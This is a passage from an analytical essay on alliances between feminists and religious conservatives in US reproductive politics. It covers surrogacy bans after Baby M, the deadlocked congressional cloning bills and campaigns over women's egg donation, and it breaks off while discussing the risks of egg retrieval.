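The Catholic Church already opposed surrogacy. The Vatican had been preparing its instruction on procreation for several years and published it in March 1987, during the trial. Newspapers immediately connected the two. In July, New Jersey's bishops submitted a brief to the state's Supreme Court that called surrogacy a new form of prostitution and a trade in human lives for profit. Feminists were using much the same language. The bishops' underlying reasons concerned marriage and procreation, but a judge or a feminist could condemn the contract without accepting those reasons.

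Both camps also valued the bond between mother and child. Conservatives saw Whitehead's refusal to part with her baby as a natural instinct, and Chesler titled her 1988 book on the case *Sacred Bond*. Chesler writes that many New Jersey Catholics joined the demonstrations. After the Church spoke out against surrogacy, some feminists accused her of "being in bed with the Pope", which she found funny.

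The allies filed separate briefs in court. Betty Friedan, Gloria Steinem, Chesler and other feminists signed one, and Jezebel's *Surrogacy Makes the Body a Worksite* quotes its warning that the surrogate becomes "a kind of reproductive technology laboratory". Two conservative women's organisations, Concerned Women for America and Eagle Forum, joined a second brief, and the bishops filed their own. Scott nevertheless calls the result an effective political alliance. The briefs show only that different groups wanted the same ruling, but the shared demonstrations support Scott's description, and they were more open than most of the cooperation Whittier found in the campaigns against pornography.

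Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington, also signed the feminists' brief. He was a useful intermediary because neither camp identified him with the other's position on abortion. In 1983 he had persuaded dozens of religious leaders, including the conservative evangelist Jerry Falwell, to oppose inheritable changes to human genes. In 1987 he helped found the National Coalition Against Surrogacy, which included women who regretted having been surrogates. They could describe the harm from experience, and legislators could be moved by them without accepting a theory of marriage or patriarchy.

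### New York, from permission to prohibition

In 1986, before most people had heard of Baby M, New York's legislature was considering a bill to allow and regulate surrogacy. Before each insemination, a judge would have had to approve the contract and check that the surrogate understood it. If she later refused to give up the child, a court could have ordered her to do so. The bill was advancing quietly in early 1987, and infertile couples and surrogates testified for it that April. In June its sponsors withdrew it after intense opposition from religious organisations and women's groups.

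Governor Mario Cuomo, who opposed surrogacy, had a state task force on medical ethics examine it. Opponents dominated the task force's hearings in May 1987. The New York State Coalition on Women's Legislative Issues testified that surrogacy contracts dehumanised women, and that a woman could not give up her parental rights before experiencing the pregnancy. In 1988 the task force recommended banning paid surrogacy and subjecting brokers to criminal penalties. Its report referred frequently to Baby M.

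Cuomo introduced a bill like this in 1989 and again in later sessions, but the legislature did not act until 1992. That year the state's Department of Health published *The Business of Surrogate Parenting*, a report on the trade in New York, where brokers arranged about 40% of the country's surrogacies. The report focused on Keane's agency, and the department urged legislators to pass the governor's bill. They passed it within months, 59 to 0 in the Senate and 104 to 39 in the Assembly.

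Helene Weinstein, a Brooklyn Democrat who supported abortion rights, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. The state's Catholic Conference, the New York Civil Liberties Union, the Women's Bar Association and the New York branch of the National Organization for Women supported it. The National Organization for Women branch argued that surrogacy threatened women's reproductive and privacy rights, so a feminist could vote for the ban without appearing to abandon those rights. A few surrogates, some infertile couples and the owner of one small agency opposed the bill. Keane hardly took part. G. Oliver Koppell, an assemblyman who voted no, pointed out that the Department of Health had found only three cases with serious problems.

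The statute made all surrogacy contracts unenforceable and prohibited payment beyond medical and legal expenses. Surrogates and couples who broke the law faced fines of up to $500, while brokers faced fines of up to $10,000 for a first offence and a felony charge for a second. Unpaid surrogacy remained legal. The law therefore focused on paid surrogacy, which feminists and Catholics were most firmly united against, and set the heaviest penalties for brokers, whom neither group wanted to protect.

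Newspapers reported it as the eighteenth state law to prohibit or severely restrict paid surrogacy, though that total depends on what counts as a restriction. A year earlier, the Los Angeles Times (1991) had counted eight states that made paid surrogacy illegal and four that banned the contracts altogether.

### California, where no ban passed

A bill to prohibit paid surrogacy also passed the California Assembly in 1988, but it failed in the state Senate. In 1991 state senator Diane Watson introduced a bill to treat the infertile couple as the child's natural parents, whatever their biological contribution. The National Coalition Against Surrogacy attacked it at once. Its co-founder Sharon Huddle, a Sacramento lawyer, asked whether that made the surrogate "a breeding machine." The legislature passed Watson's bill in 1992, but Governor Pete Wilson vetoed it, so California had no law banning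 or permitting surrogacy.

The California Supreme Court settled the matter in May 1993, in a dispute over gestational surrogacy. Anna Johnson had carried a child conceived from the egg and sperm of a married couple, the Calverts, and sought custody. The court ruled that Crispina Calvert was the legal mother because the parties had intended her to be. Justice Joyce Kennard, the only dissenter, did not call for a ban either. She praised a model law that would require advance court approval of each agreement and counselling for everyone involved (Los Angeles Times, 1993), much as New York's abandoned bill had proposed.

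The sociologist Susan Markens's *Surrogate Motherhood and the Politics of Reproduction* compares New York and California. New York's politicians came to treat surrogacy as baby-selling, while California's treated it as a way to relieve the hardship of childlessness. Yet people on both sides in both states appealed to women's choice and the best interests of the child. Because the available arguments were much the same, they cannot by themselves explain the different results.

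A coalition was not enough to produce a ban, since opponents had one in California and lost. It was not always necessary either, because the scandal could be enough where nobody powerful defended surrogacy. Nebraska's legislature voted 41 to 1 in early 1988 to make paid surrogacy contracts void, apparently after very little debate, and Scott found that legislators in several states had acted without much lobbying.

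The coalition made the clearest difference in New York in June 1987, when it stopped a bill that would probably have made surrogacy contracts enforceable. Later it helped keep the proposed ban respectable among Democrats, who might otherwise have seen it as a Catholic measure. But two states are too few to isolate its influence. New York also had a governor who kept reintroducing the ban, and the agency behind the Baby M contract was in the state.

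### Panic or sound reasons?

Scott describes the reaction to Baby M as largely a moral panic, a term sociologists use when the public, the press and politicians reinforce one another's alarm until it is out of proportion to the threat. She relies on psychological research showing that people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it. The danger of surrogacy was very easy to picture in 1987. Markens (2010), in *Interrogating Narratives About the Global Surrogacy Market*, reports that The New York Times published 131 articles on surrogate motherhood that year. But the trade was small. A New Jersey task force found only fourteen agencies, six of which had arranged forty or more surrogacies. Scott adds that later studies found few American surrogates who were poor and very few who regretted the surrogacy.

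The opponents had better reasons than the word "panic" suggests, and Scott herself accepts that some of their concerns were legitimate. The Supreme Court of New Jersey found specific failures in how Keane's agency had treated Whitehead. Her only legal advice came in a one-hour meeting about an earlier contract with another couple, from a lawyer who had an arrangement with the agency. A psychologist had warned the agency that she might find it hard to give up a child and had recommended further inquiry, but the agency told neither her nor the Sterns about the warning. Nobody had checked whether the Sterns would make suitable parents. These were faults in how the business worked, regardless of the press coverage.

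The reassuring evidence also comes mostly from surrogates who were not giving up their genetic children, because about 95% of American surrogacy contracts involved IVF by the time Scott was writing. Low rates of regret among these women are weak evidence of the risks of contracts like Whitehead's, in which the surrogate is the genetic mother. As Scott acknowledges, no study of outcomes could confirm or refute the corruption objection.

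But the failures in Whitehead's case supported regulation at least as much as prohibition. An independent lawyer and an honest psychological report might have prevented the dispute, and New York's first bill would have required a judge to examine the woman's consent. The bill's opponents could fairly reply that it would still have let a court take the baby from her. Legislators could have met that objection by giving her time after the birth to change her mind, as some states did.

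The idea of a panic explains the speed of the early laws better than it explains the opponents' beliefs. The feminist writer Gena Corea had criticised surrogacy in a 1985 book, and the Vatican began work on its instruction before Whitehead signed her contract. The idea also fits New York's statute imperfectly, because legislators passed it five years after the trial and after two official reports. Scott argues that the Department of Health revived the alarm, but legislators who had waited four years for information cannot have been acting only on panic.

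### What the scandal left unsettled

The Baby M case helped the coalition because both camps wanted to defend the mother and were willing to punish Keane. Attacks on the Sterns had less effect than attacks on Keane, probably because most people sympathised with a couple who could not have children. Unlike an essay on commodification, the case also forced politicians to take a position while reporters were watching.

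Another case might not have had the same effect. New Politics' *Full Surrogacy Now* observes that far fewer people rallied to Anna Johnson, a working-class Black single mother, than to Whitehead, who was white and married. Markens notes that the press called Johnson a "welfare cheat". But Johnson also had no genetic tie to the child, and the public had heard the arguments before, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to prejudice. Either way, campaigners could not choose when a scandal would happen or how much sympathy its victim would attract.

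Because Whitehead's contract involved payment, the allies did not have to settle their disagreement about unpaid surrogacy. Chesler, unlike the Church, accepts it between friends or relatives and wants the law to protect everyone involved. Whitehead was also the child's genetic mother, which made the charge of baby-selling easy to understand. Most of the laws that followed treated all surrogacy alike, including the still uncommon gestational form, in which the egg comes from someone other than the surrogate. Legislators had therefore never explained why the same objections should apply to gestational surrogacy, and clinics were already making it the usual arrangement.

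The attention also faded. Governor Thomas Kean of New Jersey found surrogacy "deeply, deeply disturbing" but was reluctant to ban it, and appointed a task force that studied the question for four years. Legislators introduced a bill like New York's in 1993, but it attracted little interest and they withdrew it the following year. New Jersey, where the scandal had happened, never passed a ban, and opponents of surrogacy there had only the court's ruling to rely on.

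## Fixing the scope of the demand: the cloning fight in the US Congress

Opponents of cloning could not put off their main disagreement the way opponents of surrogacy had after Baby M, because cloning a baby and cloning an embryo for research begin with the same laboratory step. Anyone drafting a ban had to decide at once whether to forbid that step or only the pregnancy.

Americans opposed cloning meant to produce a birth by 90% to 8% in a Gallup poll of May 2002, according to NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002), published by the National Right to Life Committee, a leading anti-abortion organisation. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Human Cloning* (2002), Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat who supported research cloning, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, both called for a federal law against reproductive cloning,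 but Congress never passed one.

### A first failure in 1998

Soon after Dolly's birth was announced in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, which left private laboratories free to try it. In January 1998 a Chicago scientist named Richard Seed said he would clone a human, and senators responded with two bills. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed to ban reproductive cloning. Three Republicans, Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott, proposed to ban making cloned embryos as well.

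According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Federal Policies on Cloning*, the biotechnology industry backed the Democrats' narrow ban, anti-abortion groups backed the Republicans' broad one, and nobody else lobbied visibly. The Republicans needed 60 votes to end debate and got 42, all from opponents of abortion. Kennedy told the Senate there was no need to hurry, because no reputable scientist wanted to clone a person. Afterward, nobody tried to get the Democratic bill passed, including the industry that had endorsed it. Companies apparently valued it mainly as a way to defeat the Republican bill.

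### The rival bills of 2001 to 2003

Around the start of 2001, two teams announced that they would try to produce a cloned baby, and Congress took up the subject again. The main bills of the next two years divided along the same lines.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2505 (2001) | Weldon, Stupak | Ban | Ban | Passed the House |
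| H.R. 2172 (2001) | Greenwood | Ten-year ban | Legal, with notice to the government | Did not pass |
| S. 1899 (2002) | Brownback, Landrieu | Ban | Ban | No Senate vote |
| S. 1758 (2001) | Feinstein, Kennedy | Ban | Legal, with ethical review | No Senate vote |
| S. 2439 (2002) | Specter, Feinstein, Hatch, Kennedy | Ban | Legal | No Senate vote |
| H.R. 534 (2003) | Weldon | Ban | Ban | Passed the House |

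Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and practising doctor, wrote the House bill to ban all cloning. Scientists who broke the law would have faced ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, as Willing reported in *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (2001). The bill also banned imports of any product derived from a cloned embryo, so American patients could not have used such treatments from abroad. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version with Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat who supported abortion rights.

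Agreement about cloned babies was less complete than the polls suggested. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed to outlaw cloning only when someone did it "with the intent to initiate a pregnancy" (*Cloning Legislation Being Considered by the 107th Congress*), and his ban would have expired after ten years. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, also supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but wanted Congress to reconsider it after five years if new evidence showed the technique to be safe. Weldon and Brownback would have kept the ban even if cloning became safe.

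### Could a partial ban work?

Weldon argued that a law banning only cloned babies would fail. In testimony of May 2001, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Cloning* (2004), he said it would be virtually impossible to prevent a birth once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos. He later explained that the transfer would take place in the privacy of a consulting room, and that sooner or later some doctor would do it.

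The Justice Department took his side a year later. Daniel Bryant, an assistant attorney general, wrote that clinics transfer IVF embryos thousands of times a year and that an agent watching a transfer could not tell a cloned embryo from an ordinary one. Making a cloned embryo takes visible steps and sophisticated equipment that investigators can look for. Bryant also raised the problem of a woman already pregnant with a clone. NRL News reported that Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who sponsored the partial ban, declined to speculate when a reporter asked him what would happen to a cloned child.

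Two law professors answered the argument before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Henry Greely of Stanford called it "largely silly" because it assumed that a criminal willing to defy the law would be unable to make his own embryos and would have to get one from a research laboratory. Greely expected making the embryo to be the easy part and bringing it to term the hard part. Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin added that a penalty for starting a cloned pregnancy deters a doctor equally well whether or not a cloned embryo already exists.

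Later events fit Greely's account better than Weldon's. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) lists those who claimed to have started cloned pregnancies, including Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, and two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos. None proved that a cloned baby had been born, and all were running their own projects rather than trying to steal research embryos.

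But Greely's reply does not answer a stronger version of the argument, which is that a rogue clinic could copy the technique more easily if thousands of scientists were perfecting it and publishing their methods. Andrew Kimbrell, an environmental lawyer who opposed research cloning, compared a partial ban to encouraging the manufacture of cocaine while outlawing its use. Greely proposed regulation, with review boards to approve each experiment and a limit of about 14 days on the growth of any cloned embryo. These rules would have given inspectors something to check, but they would not have helped an agent at a fertility clinic. A genetic test after birth could expose a clone and help punish the doctor, but it could not prevent the birth.

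Whatever its merits, the enforcement argument helped the coalition because it gave supporters of abortion rights a reason to vote for the total ban without accepting any claim about the moral status of the embryo. They only had to believe that cloned embryos would lead to cloned babies.

### The House votes for a total ban

The House passed Weldon's bill on 31 July 2001 by 265 votes to 162. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, 200 of 221 Republicans voted for it, along with 63 of 210 Democrats and two independents. Most of those Democrats came from conservative districts in the South and West or from blue-collar districts elsewhere.

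Both wings of the coalition had lobbied for the bill. The Catholic bishops endorsed it, and so did the public policy board of the United Methodist Church, which supported abortion rights. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, testified for it. Weldon cited these allies to show that cloning was not an abortion issue.

Sources disagree about how many supporters of abortion rights voted yes. The Center for Genetics and Society counted twelve liberal Democrats, eight of whom had perfect voting records on abortion rights. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) credited left-wing lobbyists with winning over "almost 20" Democrats who favoured abortion rights. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* gave the highest figure, 21 members with a score of at least 75% from the National Abortion Rights Action League. The counts differ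 mainly because they use different criteria for who counts as a supporter, and the last is not limited to Democrats.

Even if all 21 in the highest count had voted no, the bill would still have passed by 244 to 183. The Center itself thought the vote otherwise split largely along abortion lines. Left-wing backing made support for the bill look broader, but Republicans and conservative Democrats supplied the votes that passed it. In the Senate, where the numbers were closer, a few liberal votes could have mattered much more.

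### Two petitions that looked like one

Jeremy Rifkin, who had brought feminists and religious leaders together in earlier campaigns, organised the first progressive appeal. The Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* dates it to 2001 and lists 64 signatories, among them the writers Naomi Klein and Norman Mailer and Susan Yanow, director of the Abortion Access Project. The signatories supported legislation to prohibit cloning embryos for birth or research. Whatever their views on reproductive issues, they agreed that nobody should clone an embryo as a "resource" for experiments. They also objected to patents on embryos, commercial eugenics and a market in women's eggs.

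By early 2002 the list had grown to 68 names, not all of them from the left. The historian Elizabeth Fox-Genovese had voted for George W. Bush. Wesley J. Smith, who wrote *Strange Clonefellows* for the conservative Weekly Standard and called the signatories "leftist activists", was also on Rifkin's list.

The Center for Genetics and Society instead proposed a ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on research cloning, in a draft letter to the Senate reproduced in McCullagh's *Center for Genetics and Society urges senators to ban cloning* (2002). The moratorium would give scientists time to look for alternatives, the public time to debate, and the government time to set up a regulator for any uses that society decided to accept. The Center considered this a middle ground between a permanent ban and no restriction. Lori Andrews, the legal scholar who had defended surrogacy contracts in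 the 1980s, was an early signatory.

Rifkin's signatories endorsed legislation to prohibit research cloning, while the Center's left open whether it might one day be legal. Newspapers often missed this difference. When the Center sent its letter in March 2002 with about 100 signatures, the Boston Globe's headline said a coalition was urging "a Ban on All Human Cloning", although the article correctly described a moratorium on research cloning. In *2002*, a review of the coverage, the Center for Genetics and Society complains that most reporters told a "strange bedfellows" story without explaining how far progressive concerns differed from conservative ones.

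The campaigners had helped cause the confusion. Norsigian signed both documents. Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, signed the moratorium letter but, according to Weldon, had also urged both chambers to pass the total ban. Kimbrell asked senators for an "unlimited moratorium or ban", apparently treating the two as interchangeable.

### Second thoughts on the left

Several of the best-known signatories soon changed their minds. For *Sins of Petition*, The American Prospect contacted people on Rifkin's list and found that some had not understood the statement. The historian Howard Zinn asked the interviewer to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, and then said he regretted signing. Michael Lerner, editor of the Jewish magazine Tikkun, said he had endorsed more than he believed. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association,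 had misread the statement and then signed a petition defending research cloning. Norsigian also regretted signing Rifkin's statement. She, Lerner and the sociologist Todd Gitlin signed the Center's letter instead.

The Center lost supporters too. The political philosopher Michael Walzer said its letter "seemed to bring us too close to Senator Brownback's position". The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew because anti-abortion groups were using the petition for their own purposes, which he thought had changed its political meaning. The law professor Joel Rogers decided the campaign was wrong about both the science and the politics.

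The American Prospect supported research cloning, so it had reason to look for signatories with regrets. It named only a handful of defectors, and most of the 68 may have been content. But the petition's value came from its famous signatories, and several of them had defected. Zinn and Young had misunderstood the content, which a clearer text might have prevented. Walzer and Gans understood what they had signed but objected to the people it associated them with, as Whittier's account of the pornography campaigns would predict.

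National Journal reported that by April 2002, anti-abortion organisations such as the National Right to Life Committee were publicly playing down their part in the campaign so that their allies could approach liberal senators. Opponents of cloning had divided into three groups that coordinated by e-mail and in small meetings. Anti-abortion organisations formed Americans to Ban Cloning. William Kristol, editor of The Weekly Standard, led Stop Human Cloning, which stressed designer babies and treatments that needed no embryos. Left-wing organisations kept their own coalition and continued to demand a moratorium. Richard Doerflinger of the Catholic bishops' conference welcomed the left-wing coalition because it added arguments that did not depend on opposition to abortion.

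This was a sensible way to cooperate without merging, but the conservatives did not keep to it. The National Right to Life Committee ran advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators from North Dakota, and cited the support of environmental and women's health organisations. Brownback boasted of his environmentalist allies on television. By advertising their progressive allies, anti-abortion campaigners exposed them to the suspicion that staying in the background was meant to avoid.

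The allies also had very unequal lobbying resources. National Right to Life spent $418,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2001, according to National Journal. Richard Hayes, who directed the Center for Genetics and Society, said in 2002 that the left-wing groups had only a handful of lobbyists.

### Deadlock in the Senate

Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, had promised a debate in February or March 2002 but kept postponing it. On 10 April President Bush endorsed Brownback's bill, and 40 Nobel laureates opposed it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Hatch came out in support of research cloning on 30 April. He had long opposed abortion but did not regard a cloned embryo as a person if nobody would place it in a womb.

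In mid-May the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he would advise Bush to veto any bill that allowed research cloning. To override a veto, supporters of the partial ban would have needed two-thirds of both chambers, and the House had recently passed a total ban by more than 100 votes. National Right to Life told senators that it considered the partial ban "far worse than no legislation at all", because federal agents would have to make sure that cloned embryos did not survive. It promised to count any vote for the bill, even a vote to end debate, against the senator who cast it.

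Both sides tried to compromise in June. Feinstein's group considered stricter rules for research. Brownback, who could not find 60 votes, considered a two-year moratorium, according to Russo in *Cloning steps sideways*. Then talks on scheduling the votes collapsed. Brownback refused the Democrats' terms, which his office called unfair.

He turned to patents instead, and on 13 June proposed an amendment to a terrorism insurance bill to ban patents on human organisms, including embryos, and on the process of cloning them. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2002), he read from Rifkin's statement and attributed it to "progressive scientists", though many signatories were writers, activists and scholars in the humanities, and some had already disowned it. Specter replied that the Patent Office already refused patents on human beings, and Hatch objected to settling a complicated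 question without a hearing. Five days later the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on the insurance bill, which shut out unrelated amendments, as Russo reported in *Cloning ban delayed*. Senators had not voted directly on patents or cloning.

The House passed Weldon's ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, according to *Cloning*, a summary of that year's bills. The Senate, though now controlled by Republicans, held only hearings. Sponsors reintroduced both kinds of bill in 2005, and neither chamber passed one.

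Congress did pass two narrower laws. From 2004 its spending bills barred the Patent Office from issuing patents on human organisms, which achieved part of what Brownback had wanted. In July 2006 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to prohibit "fetus farming", meaning the use of tissue from a pregnancy started to supply it, and Bush signed the bill the next day. Both laws dealt with practices that hardly any researcher needed. In 2007 scientists produced versatile stem cells from human skin without eggs or embryos, and the dispute over research cloning became much less urgent.

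### Why no ban passed

The dispute over scope explains most of the result. Anti-abortion groups wanted a total ban, supporters of research wanted a partial one, and each side preferred no law to the other's ban. Each could block the other, so they ended up with no law, the second choice of both. Almost everyone disliked the idea of cloned babies, but neither side wanted to give up its position on research to outlaw them.

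The absence of a law was also easy to tolerate. No cloned baby had appeared, and in 2001 the Food and Drug Administration said that anyone trying to create one needed its permission. Some legal scholars doubted that the agency had this power, but the biotechnology industry was happy to rely on it. *Case Overview, Human Cloning*, a summary of the lobbying, concludes that Bush's promised veto left supporters of research cloning more content with the status quo than supporters of a total ban were.

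The total ban passed the House easily but then stalled because of the patient and research lobby. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research had about 70 member organisations, including companies, universities and patients' groups. Celebrities and former senators helped it, but its best advocates were people such as Kris Gulden, a paralysed former police officer who told the Judiciary Committee that she still walked in her dreams. Zell Miller, a conservative Democrat from Georgia, supported research cloning because his son had diabetes. Hatch spoke of the sick people who had come to see him. Opponents of cloning were divided over abortion, and the lobby also split opponents of abortion over research cloning.

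The lobby's success had little to do with public opinion. In the same Gallup poll, 61% disapproved of cloning embryos for medical research and 34% approved. But the patients and companies had much more at stake than the average disapproving voter, and Olson's theory predicts that such groups will organise better. The lobby's influence cannot explain why the partial ban failed, because the lobby officially supported it.

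Senate rules made the deadlock harder to break, though they probably did not cause it. Sponsors needed 60 votes to end debate, and Daschle, as majority leader, decided when to hold a vote. The total ban passed twice in the House, where a simple majority can act. But the Center for Genetics and Society estimated in late March 2002 that both Senate bills were a few votes short of even a simple majority. The Republican bill of 1998 had also fallen short of a majority, and a change of majority leader in 2003 did not break the deadlock.

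### What a moratorium offered each partner

In *Break the Cloning Deadlock* (2002), Hayes wrote that the stalemate would end only if both sides were willing to compromise. The obvious compromise was a moratorium on research cloning.

A moratorium suited the progressive critics because a government might one day address all their objections. They could ask for a pause without treating the embryo as a person or permanently threatening scientists with prison. But their letter set no date or test for lifting the moratorium, so The American Prospect could fairly say that it was hard to distinguish from Brownback's ban. A fixed term, or a list of the rules that had to be in place first, would have made the difference clear.

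Anti-abortion groups stood to gain votes and an immediate halt to the cloning of embryos from a moratorium. The President's Council on Bioethics showed that a moratorium could win over supporters of research cloning. In June 2002 nine of its 17 voting members favoured research cloning under regulation. Two of the nine, who had no ethical objection to the research, then switched to a moratorium because they wanted more time for discussion. In July the Council therefore recommended a four-year moratorium by 10 votes to 7. Some members complained that the option had been introduced late and debated too little.

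By accepting a moratorium, conservatives would have treated the killing of embryos as a question to revisit, when they believed it was always wrong. They would also have had to win again when it expired, or see it lapse as Louisiana's cloning law did. Brownback's version covered all cloning for two years, so it would have banned cloned babies only temporarily, when the Center for Genetics and Society wanted a permanent ban.

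Supporters of research had little reason to accept either version. They expected scientists to move abroad or change fields during a pause, and without a law the work could continue.

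## Cooperating without merging: the campaigns over human eggs

Cloning research needed women to supply eggs, so its opponents could also object to the risk to those women. In March 2003 Senator Brownback, whose bill to ban all cloning had stalled, chaired a hearing published as *Cloning: A Risk to Women?* The argument suited a left-right coalition because people could oppose harm to donors without agreeing about the embryo's moral status.

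Campaigners still had to decide how closely to work together. Some supporters and opponents of abortion rights signed a joint statement. Other supporters of abortion rights raised the same concerns under their own name and kept away from conservatives who repeated those concerns.

### A pro-choice campaign in California

In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, a plan to spend $3 billion of public money on stem cell research. The Pro-Choice Alliance Against Prop 71 had opposed it, as had the Catholic Church and anti-abortion activists, according to Women's e-News' *California's Prop 71 Divides Debate on Stem Cells* (2004). The alliance supported embryonic stem cell research in general but thought this initiative would expose poor women to a trade in their bodies.

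By March 2005 Judy Norsigian, who had signed both progressive petitions on cloning, was campaigning with the lawyer Susan Berke Fogel and others as the Pro-Choice Alliance for Responsible Research. The name made clear that the group supported abortion rights. One of its witnesses, Francine Coeytaux, began her *Testimony on Egg Retrieval to California Senate Committee* (2005) by mentioning her work on introducing emergency contraception and the abortion pill.

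The alliance wanted regulation and made five recommendations to the legislature, which *Unregulated Stem Cell Research May Put Women's Health At Risk* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2005) lists. Researchers would have to collect eggs in the safest way available, for instance from women who were already having their ovaries removed or their tubes tied. Before giving healthy women hormones to produce many eggs at once, they would have to wait for an independent review of the drugs and for better safety data. Each woman would also have her own doctor, who had no connection to the research.

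In a statement reprinted in California Stem Cell Report's *Text of Fogel Statement* (2007), Fogel later suggested other materials that scientists could use in the meantime, including embryos left over from IVF and eggs that had failed to fertilise. A campaign that included Catholics could not have made this suggestion, because taking stem cells from a leftover embryo destroys it.

### Hands Off Our Ovaries

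The joint campaign, Hands Off Our Ovaries, began on International Women's Day, 8 March 2006. Its press release, reprinted in *International Women's Day* (Pinto, 2006), announced a coalition of "pro-choice and pro-life women". The founders included Diane Beeson, a sociologist at California State University, East Bay, who supported abortion rights, and Jennifer Lahl, who did not. Josephine Quintavalle spoke for Comment on Reproductive Ethics, a British group opposed to embryo research. Two Italian feminist writers, Paola Tavella and Alessandra Di Pietro, also supported the campaign.

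They demanded a moratorium on extracting eggs for research until science and public debate had produced enough information for "adequate informed consent", Kathryn Jean Lopez reported in National Review Online. Lahl's own organisation, the Center for Bioethics and Culture, reprinted the article as *Chicks Protect Their Eggs* (2006). According to First Things' *Hands Off Our Ovaries!*, the moratorium would not have affected fertility treatment.

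These terms suited both sides for much the same reasons as the moratorium on research cloning proposed to Congress, since hardly any embryos could be cloned without fresh eggs. They also had the same gap, because the founders did not specify what study or complication rate would be enough to end their moratorium.

The exemption for fertility treatment kept IVF, the issue most likely to split the campaigners, out of the campaign. The exemption was hard to justify on medical grounds. A woman selling eggs to a couple takes the same kinds of drugs and undergoes the same operation as one supplying a laboratory, and far more women were selling to couples. The campaigners could reply that a couple had a realistic chance of a baby, whereas cloning had not produced any treatments.

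Lahl announced in *Sign the Manifesto and Buy the Shirt* (2006) that supporters were collecting signatures for a manifesto and could buy a shirt. In October an Australian branch opened to fight a bill legalising research cloning, but parliament passed the bill in December. In November 2007 Beeson sat on a panel in California with the director of the Life Legal Defense Foundation, an anti-abortion organisation, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Trading on the Female Body Recap* (2007).

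The partnership was less equal than its list of founders suggests. Every Woman First, another organisation Lahl had founded, sponsored the website, according to *First, Do No Harm*, published by the American Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB). The conference was itself promoting the campaign. Feminists who joined therefore relied on a conservative ally for the campaign's public face. Hands Off Our Ovaries had evidently lapsed by 2015, when Lahl wrote that it was time to "resurrect" it. Lahl went on to organise campaigns against surrogacy.

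Norsigian's demands were not much milder. In 2006 she asked Congress for a moratorium on all research cloning until there were better safety data on the drugs. But because she spoke for her own organisation, she could add that she supported most embryonic stem cell research and disagreed with President Bush about it.

### The Missouri brochure

That summer conservatives in Missouri used warnings from Norsigian and her colleagues in a campaign that the women opposed. In November voters would decide on Amendment 2, which would protect any stem cell research that federal law allowed. The amendment banned "human cloning", but defined it as an attempt to start a pregnancy, so research cloning would be legal. Opponents considered the definition a trick.

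Focus on the Family, a national evangelical organisation, mailed a brochure, "Women's Voices Against Cloning", to more than 90,000 homes. It argued that the research would exploit women by luring them into dangerous egg donation, and quoted Norsigian and Sujatha Jesudason of the Center for Genetics and Society. According to Right Wing Watch, its 16 pages did not mention the religious debate about when life begins, which was the main reason for the opposition. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Women's risk is issue in Missouri stem cell debate* reported that the Southern Baptist preacher Rick Scarborough told a rally in a Jefferson City church he couldn't remember when "radical feminists" had last lined up with him, and the crowd roared with laughter.

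Norsigian accused Focus on the Family of "obfuscating" her language, according to Get Real News' *Misrepresentation on Stem Cell Research* (2006). On 12 August Jesudason and Norsigian published a letter in the Post-Dispatch, *Groups' focus is safety of egg donors* (2006). They acknowledged that the statements were theirs and stood by their concern for donors, but objected that the brochure had used them to support an organisation whose values were "diametrically opposed to ours". They also said they supported most embryonic stem cell research, given proper safeguards.

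Staying separate had not protected the two women, since anyone could quote what they had published. But their protest was credible because they had never signed anything with Focus on the Family. Even so, they had to spend part of the campaign disowning a brochure, time they could have spent arguing for protection of donors.

Missouri's conservatives may have been sincere about the danger. Cindy Province, a nurse and Southern Baptist who campaigned against the amendment, said cloning would require hundreds of thousands of eggs, probably from students or poor women. In the Missouri Baptists' newspaper, Palmeri (2006), in *Women's health issue linked to cloning*, reported that Province was offended when Donn Rubin, who campaigned for the amendment, called the issue "concocted". She had reason to object, because the rule that supporters pointed to would not have reduced the demand for eggs.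 It forbade creating embryos by fertilisation solely for research, but cloning does not involve fertilisation.

The amendment also banned buying and selling eggs for stem cell research, which was a better answer. But a television advertisement shown during the World Series avoided the issue of research by focusing on fertility clinics. In it, the actress Patricia Heaton told viewers that Amendment 2 made it "a constitutional right for fertility clinics to pay women for eggs". The amendment's definition of a sale excluded payments by fertility clinics, which were already legal in Missouri. But Heaton was attacking a trade that Hands Off Our Ovaries had left alone.

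Lahl told Lopez that the egg issue was going to make a difference. Ballotpedia's *Missouri Stem Cell Research Act, Amendment 2 (2006)* records that voters approved the amendment on 7 November. According to Associated Press' *Stem cell opponents to continue seeking restrictions in Missouri* (2006), it passed by fewer than 47,000 votes out of nearly 2.1 million, about two percentage points, although its supporters had outspent opponents by nearly $27 million. Both the egg argument and the churches, which had been mobilising voters who objected to destroying embryos, may have helped to make the result close, but nobody has separated their effects.

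### How dangerous is egg retrieval?

Missourians Against Human Cloning warned in a pamphlet that up to 35% of women who undergo ovarian stimulation suffer health consequences, some as serious as stroke, organ failure and death. A reader could easily conclude that a third of donors were seriously injured.

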